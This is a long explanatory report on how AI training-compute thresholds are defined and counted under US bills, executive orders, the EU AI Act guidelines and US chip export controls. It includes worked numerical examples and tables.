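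Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, lists only five companies that currently qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The required number of operations is ten times lower than in the state laws, but the money test is the main reason smaller developers are excluded. A company that earns little and spends $900 million a year on research would be exempt no matter how large its model is.

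Hashim and other critics objected mainly to other parts of the draft, such as the difficulty of blocking a dangerous model and the limits on state action. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had said it would revise the draft. The announced changes concern how the draft would override state laws.

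The federal government has also tried identifying models without counting operations. Executive Order 14409, from 2026, calls for a classified testing process to decide whether an AI system is a "covered frontier model" based on its cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Testing capabilities is closer to measuring the risk the government cares about, and a small but dangerous model could be covered even if its training used few operations. But a developer can't run the test before it has built the model.

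### One developer under each rule

Suppose an American company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. It rents 60,000 H100s, which run at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. The base model takes about 39 days and the reinforcement learning two weeks. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental costs about $153 million, including $111 million for the base model. The company had revenue of $300 million last year and spends $400 million a year on AI research and development.

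The table treats every text as if it were law today, in the version described above.

| Text | Total that counts | Is the developer covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 8 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Unclear, because the order does not specify whether later training counts |
| SB 1047 | Probably 8 × 10²⁵ | Probably not, because the base model was not a covered model when the later training began |
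| SB 53 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes, but not as a large frontier developer |
| RAISE, as signed | 8 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Unclear, although the $100 million condition is met either way |
| RAISE, as amended | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes, but not as a large frontier developer |
| Treasury rule | At least 8 × 10²⁵ | No, but an American could not invest in a Chinese company developing the same model |
| FRONTIER Act | 1.1 × 10²⁶, if it counts as the state laws do | Depends on the revenue threshold |
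| Anthropic's framework | At least 8 × 10²⁵ | No, because its revenue and research spending are too low |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Depends on the model's results in classified cyber tests |

The table would change considerably if the company had revenue of $600 million, all from AI. It would then be a large frontier developer in California and New York, and Anthropic's framework would also cover it, even though its model and chips would be the same.

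When SB 53 starts to apply depends on the company's plans. If the company intended from the beginning to do this much reinforcement learning, it was arguably a frontier developer on the first day of base training, because the definition includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power. If it decided on the reinforcement learning later, it could have released the base model without a report under SB 53, because the total doesn't pass 10²⁶ operations until about ten days into the reinforcement learning.

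A margin of 10 per cent above the threshold is also small compared with the uncertainty in the count. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not define "operation". If the developer counts each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of two, its total falls to roughly 5.5 × 10²⁵ and neither law applies. A regulator would have good reason to insist on the usual count of two, but the developer could point out that neither law mentions this convention.

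Reinforcement learning is another source of doubt, because much of the computation goes into having the model produce attempts at a task, which is inference. The software adjusts the model's parameters only afterwards. Suppose the attempts took 2 × 10²⁵ of the company's 3 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning. Leaving out the attempts gives a total of 9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems broad enough to include the attempts, since the developer produces them only to train the model. Executive Order 14110 referred to the computing power used to train a model, and a developer could have argued for either including the attempts or leaving them out.

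## Which computation counts under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act is clearer than Executive Order 14110 about whether to count the computation used to generate training data, because one of the Act's recitals explicitly includes it. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, has also published guidelines on what to count. But the guidelines use "training compute" in two senses, so a developer can calculate two different totals for the same model.

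### What the Act itself provides

Article 51 applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks well and which other companies can build into their products. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used a "cumulative amount of computation" greater than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act classes a model with those capabilities as having systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

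Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Unlike Executive Order 14110, the Act does not mention operations on whole numbers. Neither article lists the activities that belong to training.

Recital 111 comes closer to specifying which computation counts. It includes computation that goes into activities "intended to enhance" what the model can do before it is deployed, and its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Synthetic data is material that a model has produced, such as practice questions with worked answers. A recital helps courts interpret the articles of an EU law but is not itself a rule. Under Recital 111, the developer's purpose matters as well as the number of operations.

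### Two meanings of "training compute"

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give most of the detail on which computation counts. They do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative amount of computation used to train the model. As a general rule, this includes all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

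The narrow meaning applies to a lower threshold, which the Commission uses to judge whether a model is general-purpose. A model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had set the figure at 10²² FLOP, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The threshold is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

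Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²² operations to generate private training data and another 8 × 10²² to train a small language model on it. The narrow total is 8 × 10²², which is below 10²³. Someone who applied the cumulative meaning by mistake would get 1.2 × 10²³ and conclude that the model was probably general-purpose. The mistake is easy to make because the guidelines refer readers to paragraph 115 for the definition. Paragraph 115 is about enforcement, and the definition is in paragraph 118.

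The next table applies both meanings to the activities the guidelines mention. The Commission wrote its list of exclusions for the cumulative total, so some answers in the middle column are inferences from the narrow definition.

| Activity | Narrow total (for the 10²³ criterion) | Cumulative total (for the 10²⁵ threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters in pre-training or fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
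| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | No, read literally | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Not specified | Yes |
| Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No | No |
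| Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one | No | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's answers | No | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not specified | No |

Several of these exclusions are hard to derive from the general rule. Training a large "parent" model plainly contributes to what a model distilled from it can do, but the Commission does not count that training. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations on the parent and 3 × 10²⁴ on the distilled model, and the distilled model would be well below the threshold. Of the parent's operations, the EU guidelines count only those used to generate private training material for the smaller model. New York's RAISE Act, in the version signed in December 2025, would have dealt with such a distilled model separately.

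### How a provider estimates the total

Providers may choose any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. The Commission describes two methods and demonstrates them on unnamed models.

The hardware-based method is the chip-time calculation applied earlier to EngGPT2. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 chip time to train. The example assumes that each chip ran at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, which gives a total of about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

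The architecture-based method counts operations as OpenAI did for AlexNet. For many language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, called the forward pass, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its total is about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is below 10²³, while a model with only 600 million parameters is above it because it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

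The two methods can give very different results. The model trained on H100s has about a billion parameters, so the architecture formula would give 6.5 × 10²³ only if the model had trained on almost 110 trillion tokens, three times the largest data set in the Commission's other examples. More likely, the chips ran well below half their peak speed or did other work for some of the hours. The Commission's figure for this model may therefore be wrong by much more than 30 per cent.

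Operations at every numerical precision count equally, whichever method a provider uses. But the hardware calculation uses the chip's peak speed, which depends on precision. A provider that trained in 8-bit arithmetic on H100s but entered their 16-bit peak would report half the correct amount.

The 30 per cent margin applies to the accuracy of the estimate and does not move the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission if its estimate is above 10²⁵ and must keep monitoring its use of computation if the estimate is lower. But if the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on the other side of the threshold and still be within the permitted margin.

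### A model that crosses the line because of its data

By the architecture formula, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (7 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

Some of those 7 trillion tokens are synthetic. The developer used an earlier model of the same size to generate 5 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth for training. Generating tokens needs only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token, so this took 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²), or 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission also counts the computation used to generate the discarded tokens. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the computation for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten.

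| What the developer counts | Total in FLOP | True total, if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Training only, because the synthetic data is public | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.09 × 10²⁵ |
| Training, plus writing the tokens it kept | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.12 × 10²⁵ |
| Training, plus writing all 5 trillion tokens | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.35 × 10²⁵ |

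If the data is private, the last row is the right one under the guidelines, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The choice of what to count determines whether the estimate is above or below the 10²⁵ threshold. But all three ranges include that threshold, and an honest measurement error could easily have a larger effect than the choice.

The Commission asks providers to give the estimate in their notification to two significant figures. An estimate of 1.04 × 10²⁵ therefore rounds to 1.0 × 10²⁵, which does not appear to exceed the threshold.

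Publishing the data would take the developer back below the threshold. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other data on the internet. That reason doesn't apply to a company that generated the data itself and knows exactly how much compute it used, but the exclusion still covers that company. The guidelines also don't specify when the data must become public, or whether releasing the half-trillion tokens that the developer kept is enough to exclude the compute used to generate the ones it discarded. A developer could presumably ask the Commission. A company with valuable data might prefer the extra duties to publishing it.

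Using a smaller model to generate the data would also keep the total below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A model with 20 billion parameters would need a tenth as many operations for the same number of tokens, and the total would be 8.6 × 10²⁴. If the developer bought the data from another company, the operations would still count, because the rule covers private synthetic data regardless of who generated it, though the buyer may not know how many tokens the seller discarded.

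The developer should estimate the cumulative total before the main pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. If its plan includes the synthetic data from the beginning, the duty to notify arises before there is a model to examine. If it decides halfway through training to generate more data, the duty arises then.

### Why "cumulative compute" is hard to pin down

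*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by four outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends leaving most synthetic data generation out of the total. The experts found no scientific consensus on which activities belong in it, partly because training keeps changing. They estimate that fine-tuning the largest Llama 3 model on example answers took about 1 per cent as many operations as pre-training it, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of the total compute for its R1 model on later training to improve the model's reasoning. They write that they would probably not have expected that shift a year earlier.

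Frequent updates make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Any definition a regulator chooses also gives developers a reason to move work into activities it excludes.

Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This test applies regardless of what a technique is called.

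The study's main illustration is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations to choose each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on the resulting move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training step would therefore miss more than 99 per cent of the work. The study counts the search because the positions from these games reflected what the program could do at that moment and would have lost much of their value for training a different program.

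This example shows that the Commission's narrow definition is ambiguous. The study and the guidelines both refer to computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. The study includes AlphaGo Zero's search, but a reader of the guidelines could reasonably include only the training step. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but reinforcement learning for language models works in a similar way. There, the cumulative total clearly includes the computation used for the model's attempts at tasks, but it is uncertain whether the narrow total does.

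Under the study's test, the 5 trillion synthetic tokens in the worked example would not count, because an earlier model wrote them, the developer can store them, and they would be just as useful for training something else, like a data set written by people. If the new model had written the same number of tokens as attempts during its own reinforcement learning, they would count. The distinction has some logic, but it requires a regulator to judge how useful data would have been to somebody else. It also conflicts with recital 111, which expressly lists synthetic data generation, as the study acknowledges.

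The study also gives a practical reason not to count such data. One developer may keep one answer in ten and another one in a hundred, so two identical training examples can take very different amounts of computation to produce. The Commission's rule allows this difference, so the more selective developer reports the larger total.

The guidelines and the study also disagree about merged models. Suppose a developer trains ten models separately, with 2 × 10²⁴ operations each, and uses their parameters as the starting point for one larger model. The guidelines count the training of all ten, so the total is 2 × 10²⁵ before any further training. The study would by default count only the largest of the ten for this technique, so the total would start at 2 × 10²⁴. It acknowledges that developers could exploit this rule to hide computation, but found no evidence of anyone doing so.

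Under the guidelines, a provider can choose a single method. To make estimates more reliable, Erben and colleagues would require providers to use both the hardware and the architecture method and take the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two results. (Their annex specifies the harmonic mean instead, which would give nearly the same answer.) In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the Commission's margin. If the hardware estimate for the training in the worked example were 1.4 times the architecture estimate, it would be about 1.18 × 10²⁵, and the geometric mean would be 9.9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

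The study would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. In the worked example, generating the synthetic data accounts for 19 per cent. The guidelines contain no such allowance, so whether the model passes the threshold depends on an activity that providers would not have to track in detail under the study's approach.

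The study seems to confuse the number of operations with the energy they use when it discusses BitNet models, which store most of their parameters as single bits. It recommends counting the operations these models actually perform, but then suggests replacing the six in the architecture formula with 0.16. That figure is six divided by 38, the factor by which BitNet's arithmetic saves energy, but an operation that uses less energy is still one operation. This would reduce the training total in the worked example from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to about 2.2 × 10²³, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule that precision makes no difference. A provider might have a better argument under Article 3(67) if the model calculates with whole numbers.

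### When another company modifies the model

Anything the original provider does to a model after pre-training, even after release, counts as work on the same model, and the compute used is added to that model's total. If another company modifies the model using more than one-third of the original's training compute, that company probably becomes the provider of the modified model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note, points out that this one-third rule does not apply to original developers.

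The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more operations. Under a fixed threshold, someone who modified a large model would be more likely to count as a provider than someone who made the same change to a small one.

Here too, the meaning of "training compute" depends on the original model. If that model has systemic risk, the cumulative meaning applies, so the modifier has to include the computation used to generate private data. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model, only computation that directly updates parameters counts.

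Companies often keep their training totals secret. A modifier who cannot be expected to know the original model's total, and cannot estimate it, uses a third of the relevant threshold instead of a third of that total. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. The substitute can be much stricter than the ordinary rule, so modifiers have good reason to ask for the total. If training the original model took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier who knows this may use up to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before meeting the criterion, fifteen times as much as one who must use the substitute.

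A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess the risk and reduce it.

The rule leaves a gap like the one in California's SB 53, but smaller. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but the second company added only 22 per cent of the original amount, so it does not become a provider. The first company's total stays at 9 × 10²⁴ because the later work was not done on its behalf, so neither company has passed the threshold. If the second company instead adds 3.5 × 10²⁴, or 39 per cent, it becomes a provider. It would then probably have to include the original training in its total, since the guidelines count the training of any existing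 parameters that a developer builds on. Its total would be 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply.

### Where training ends and use begins

Running a model counts towards the total when it produces training data but not when it serves customers, even though the chips may perform the same operations in both cases.

Suppose the earlier model had written its 5 trillion tokens as answers to paying customers, and the company then trained the new model on the best of them. Recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities, and the company intended those answers for its customers. On this reading, the 2 × 10²⁴ operations don't count. But the guidelines include the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data, with no condition on why the developer ran them. The Commission would probably hesitate to count the answers the company never reused, but it could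 make a fair case for counting those it trained on.

The recital's phrase "prior to deployment" is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which tell providers to monitor the cumulative total throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. On the Commission's view, a company that releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations and later improves it with another 2 × 10²⁴ has passed the threshold. The company could object that the second amount came after deployment, and the Commission could answer that the improved version had not yet been deployed. The Commission's reading seems more sensible, since otherwise a provider could avoid the threshold by releasing an unfinished model early.

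The total does not include the computation a model uses to answer customers. In *Beyond Training*, a paper that classifies ways of governing AI while it runs, Ansari (2026) compares the EU threshold, the one in Executive Order 14110 and Britain's non-statutory approach, and finds all of them "silent on inference". This is correct for answering customers but slightly too strong for the EU rules as a whole, because the recital names synthetic data generation, which is also inference.

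Ansari considers this omission a serious gap because a developer can train a smaller model, stay below the threshold, and make up the lost capability with inference-time scaling. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model computes more while answering. Developers already sell models that use inference-time scaling.

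To add inference to the threshold, a regulator would first have to decide whether "inference compute" means the compute used for one request or for all use of the model. A 1,000-token reply from the 200-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A single reply would have to be 25 trillion tokens long to reach 10²⁵, so the existing threshold would never apply to one request and the regulator would need a far lower one. If all use counts, the model would reach 10²⁵ after 25 billion 1,000-token replies, or about eight months for a service that sends 100 million a day.

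The total compute used to run a model mostly measures its popularity. The model is no more capable after its 25-billionth reply than after its first. The provider also can't know this total before release, and being known by then is one of the main reasons for using training compute. If anyone can download the model, the provider might never know the total. A limit on compute for each request is closer to Ansari's concern, because longer reasoning improves the answer. But a user could divide a hard problem among thousands of small requests, and checking for this would mean monitoring what people ask. Ansari accepts that such monitoring affects privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does.

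Erben and colleagues would keep ordinary inference out of the total because the companies that use a model, rather than its developer, decide how much computation to use for each answer. This argument is less convincing when the developer runs the service itself. A better defence of the present rule is that the Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its training total. The Commission could use this power to cover a model that becomes dangerous only when it reasons for a long time, although someone would have to discover the danger by testing the model. Ansari also wants to keep training thresholds, but only to identify the models that need closer attention.

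### The threshold since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the amendments respond to practical problems such as missing technical standards. The amendments did not change the training threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July. Neither the threshold nor the guidelines appear to have changed between then and early December.

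In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations within months. The Commission had not committed to an update.

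Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. The Commission can do this without new legislation, through a delegated act, which changes details of an existing law.

It is also debatable whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend raising it to 10²⁶, because they think that 10²⁵ covers too many older models and that regulators should concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced. Their projections of how many models would have passed 10²⁵ ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

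If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the model in the worked example would be far below it, whichever operations its developer counted. The substitute figure for companies that modify a model with systemic risk would also rise, to 3.3 × 10²⁵, because the guidelines define it as a third of the threshold. But the same questions about discarded tokens and published data would arise for a model with ten times as many training operations.

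Some campaigners are more concerned about whether the reported totals are true. In an open letter, three civil-society organisations, with support from two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, ask the EU to build the capacity to check how much computation providers say they used (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Comparing a hardware estimate with an architecture estimate can reveal careless mistakes, but Erben and colleagues warn that it cannot detect a provider who falsifies the information behind both.

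## How do export controls define computing power?

US export law defines computing power as a speed, because an exporter has to know whether a chip needs a licence before it leaves the country, when nobody has used it yet. The law used this kind of definition long before governments took an interest in training runs, but the formula has changed as computers have changed. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the US Department of Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls, rated computers by composite theoretical performance. It switched to adjusted peak performance in 2006, and since 2023 it has rated AI chips by total processing performance (TPP).

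### Why the 2006 formula ignored short numbers

Composite theoretical performance estimated how many operations a whole computer could carry out per second, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For each processor, the formula adjusted the speed for word length, which is the number of bits in the numbers it handled:

> score = operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a 16-bit operation counted as half. A processor that could do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation therefore scored twice as high for 16-bit work as for 64-bit work, even if its owner only wanted it for 64-bit scientific work.

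By the 2000s cheap processors everywhere had this ability, because it helps with sound and video. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that counting short operations overstated the scientific capability of such systems by up to a factor of two. The old formula was also difficult to calculate, and it did not distinguish clusters of off-the-shelf processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which the government considered far more important for national security.

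Raising the limit had not solved the problem, because a higher limit exempts more machines but can't correct a ranking that puts the wrong ones near the top. One control level stood at 260 MTOPS until 1998, and by 2002 the president had raised the threshold for exports of high-performance computers to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO (2006), the auditing office of Congress.

The United States agreed on the replacement, adjusted peak performance, with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. The measure counts only 64-bit floating-point operations. It multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, to reflect roughly how the two kinds of machine perform on real applications. The control level was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector computer reached at a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations per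 second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

People had also suggested counting processors, or adding memory and network bandwidth to the formula. BIS reports that all these alternatives were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

### Why short numbers came back

The reasoning behind the 2006 formula, adjusted peak performance, does not hold for AI. The formula counts only 64-bit calculations, which developers rarely use to train models, so it ignores most of what they want an H100 for. When BIS restricted AI chips in October 2022, it kept the formula for computers and wrote a separate test for chips.

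That test covered a chip if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 for its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

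A year later BIS dropped the condition on data exchange because, as quoted in the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". BIS had also received another complaint about complexity, from a commenter who said that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rejects that criticism but says that the new text simplifies the calculations.

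The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have stayed below 4,800 by selling several small chips in place of one large one. The stricter of two categories covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The other category covers chips somewhat below these limits. (A chip that nobody designed or markets for data centres is outside both if it scores less than 4,800.)

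Suppose a data-centre chip scores 2,000 and measures 250 square millimetres. Its density is 8, so it falls in the stricter category. If a chip with the same score measures 800 square millimetres, its density is 2.5 and neither category applies. A buyer would need about eight of either chip to match one H100, but eight of the larger ones contain nearly eight times as much silicon as one H100, so using them to get around the rule is expensive. The area includes only circuits made with modern types of transistor, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by attaching cheap silicon from an older process.

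### The score of an H100

The formula for TPP is:

> TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add instructions per second (in trillions) × bit length

Manufacturers already count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so in practice the score is the published speed times the bit length. The rule uses speeds without sparsity and takes the chip's highest score across number formats.

| Number format | H100's peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Operations in one hour at peak, each counted equally |
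|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 2,144 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 16-bit | 989 | 15,824 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ |

Going from 16-bit to 8-bit operations doubles the chip's speed but halves the weight given to each operation, so the score stays at about 15,800. The EU's guidelines count every operation equally, so under them an hour of 8-bit work on the same chip is twice as much computation as an hour of 16-bit work.

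Both methods can be right for their purpose. An exporter can't know which format the buyer will use. Suppose an export rule counted all operations equally and set the limit at 1,500 trillion per second. The H100 would exceed it because of its 8-bit speed. Nvidia could then switch off the 8-bit circuits and sell the chip legally at 989 trillion, and a customer who trains in 16-bit numbers would notice no difference. Under the TPP formula, switching off those circuits lowers the score only from 15,832 to 15,824.

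When a model is finished, its developer has already chosen the number format, and the number of training operations depends on the model's size and its data. If a training threshold weighted operations by bit length, a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve the model's total. The model would have the same number of parameters and the same training data, and would probably be about as capable. Regulators use training compute as a guide to capability, and weighting would make it a worse one.

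The weighting in TPP works well only if speed doubles when the bit length halves. A chip that tripled its speed on going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would score 50% higher than if its speed had only doubled, even if its buyer never used 4-bit numbers.

### What the score leaves out: the limits for China

TPP measures only calculation, not memory bandwidth. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2 for the less strict category. Yet its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's 3,350. That makes the H20 good at running models, because memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, because of its bandwidth.

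Memory bandwidth has since become part of the rules for China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, BIS reviews licence applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

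Two existing products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, fall within these limits. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

US law thus has two TPP limits for the same trade, and they are easy to mix up. An exporter needs a licence for a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and has a reasonable chance of getting one if the TPP is below 21,000 and the exporter meets other conditions. For example, the exporter must certify that there is enough supply for American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires an independent party in the United States to test the chip and verify its performance.

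### Quotas for chips and a threshold for models

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*) used both kinds of measure. It revised the controls on chips and added a control on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced models. Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025), a law firm, compares the rule to the Allied Powers' rationing system in the First World War. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to chips, arms-embargoed countries such as China had none, and dozens of countries in between had national caps measured in TPP.

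The next table converts the rule's main figures into H100s, along with a figure from a rule of November 2026.

| TPP | What the figure was for | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Remote access for Chinese companies that counts as "significant" (2026) | about 760 |
| 26.9 million | Yearly purchases by one recipient that needed no licence (2025) | about 1,700 |
| 253 million | Shipments for which a buyer in an allied country had to certify its plans to BIS in advance (2025) | about 16,000 |
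| 790 million | Cap for most countries in the middle group until 2027 (2025) | about 50,000 |

Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, a note by another law firm, describes the 26.9 million as "low amounts of compute". A later rule treats less than half of that as a significant amount. The two rules are consistent, because Chinese companies could not use the 2025 exception, but the comparison shows that "low" and "significant" tell the reader little without a number and a purpose.

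For models, the control covered unpublished weights if training had taken a total of at least 10²⁶ operations.

The two limits were only loosely connected. A country that had filled its cap with 50,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ operations in 58 days using 16-bit arithmetic, as in the earlier example. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would shorten this to 29 days without using any more of the cap. A recipient with 1,700 H100s would need almost five years using 16-bit arithmetic.

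The training threshold also affected companies that rented out chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, as reproduced in the AGORA database, lists a new warning sign for exporters, which is that their cloud services will help certain foreign-owned companies train a model covered by the weights control. Buyers in allied countries had to promise not to transfer the chips outside that group, and JD Supra notes that the promise also covered cloud access.

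BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months, which caused confusion about older controls. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they were located, and the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section. Exporters asked BIS whether the requirement had lapsed along with the rule (Holland & Knight, 2026), and BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies even to subsidiaries that operate in other countries.

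The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026. It deleted the entry for model weights, and with it the test based on training operations.

### Is renting a chip an export?

For many years, US export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS gave this advice in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant shipping hardware, sending code or letting someone abroad download it. A customer who rents a chip receives only the results of calculations, and the chip stays where it is.

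The controls restricted who could possess the hardware, but generally not who could rent its computing capacity. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, needed a licence to buy a single H100, but could generally rent ten thousand of them from a nearby data centre without one.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule, closes much of this gap without classifying rental as an export. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will give a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to a "significant volume of computing power". If a data centre abroad takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need a licence too. In effect, the rule treats a change of customer as a transfer of the chip, even if the chip stays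 in place. BIS says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that this brings the rules for remote access closer to those for physical shipment.

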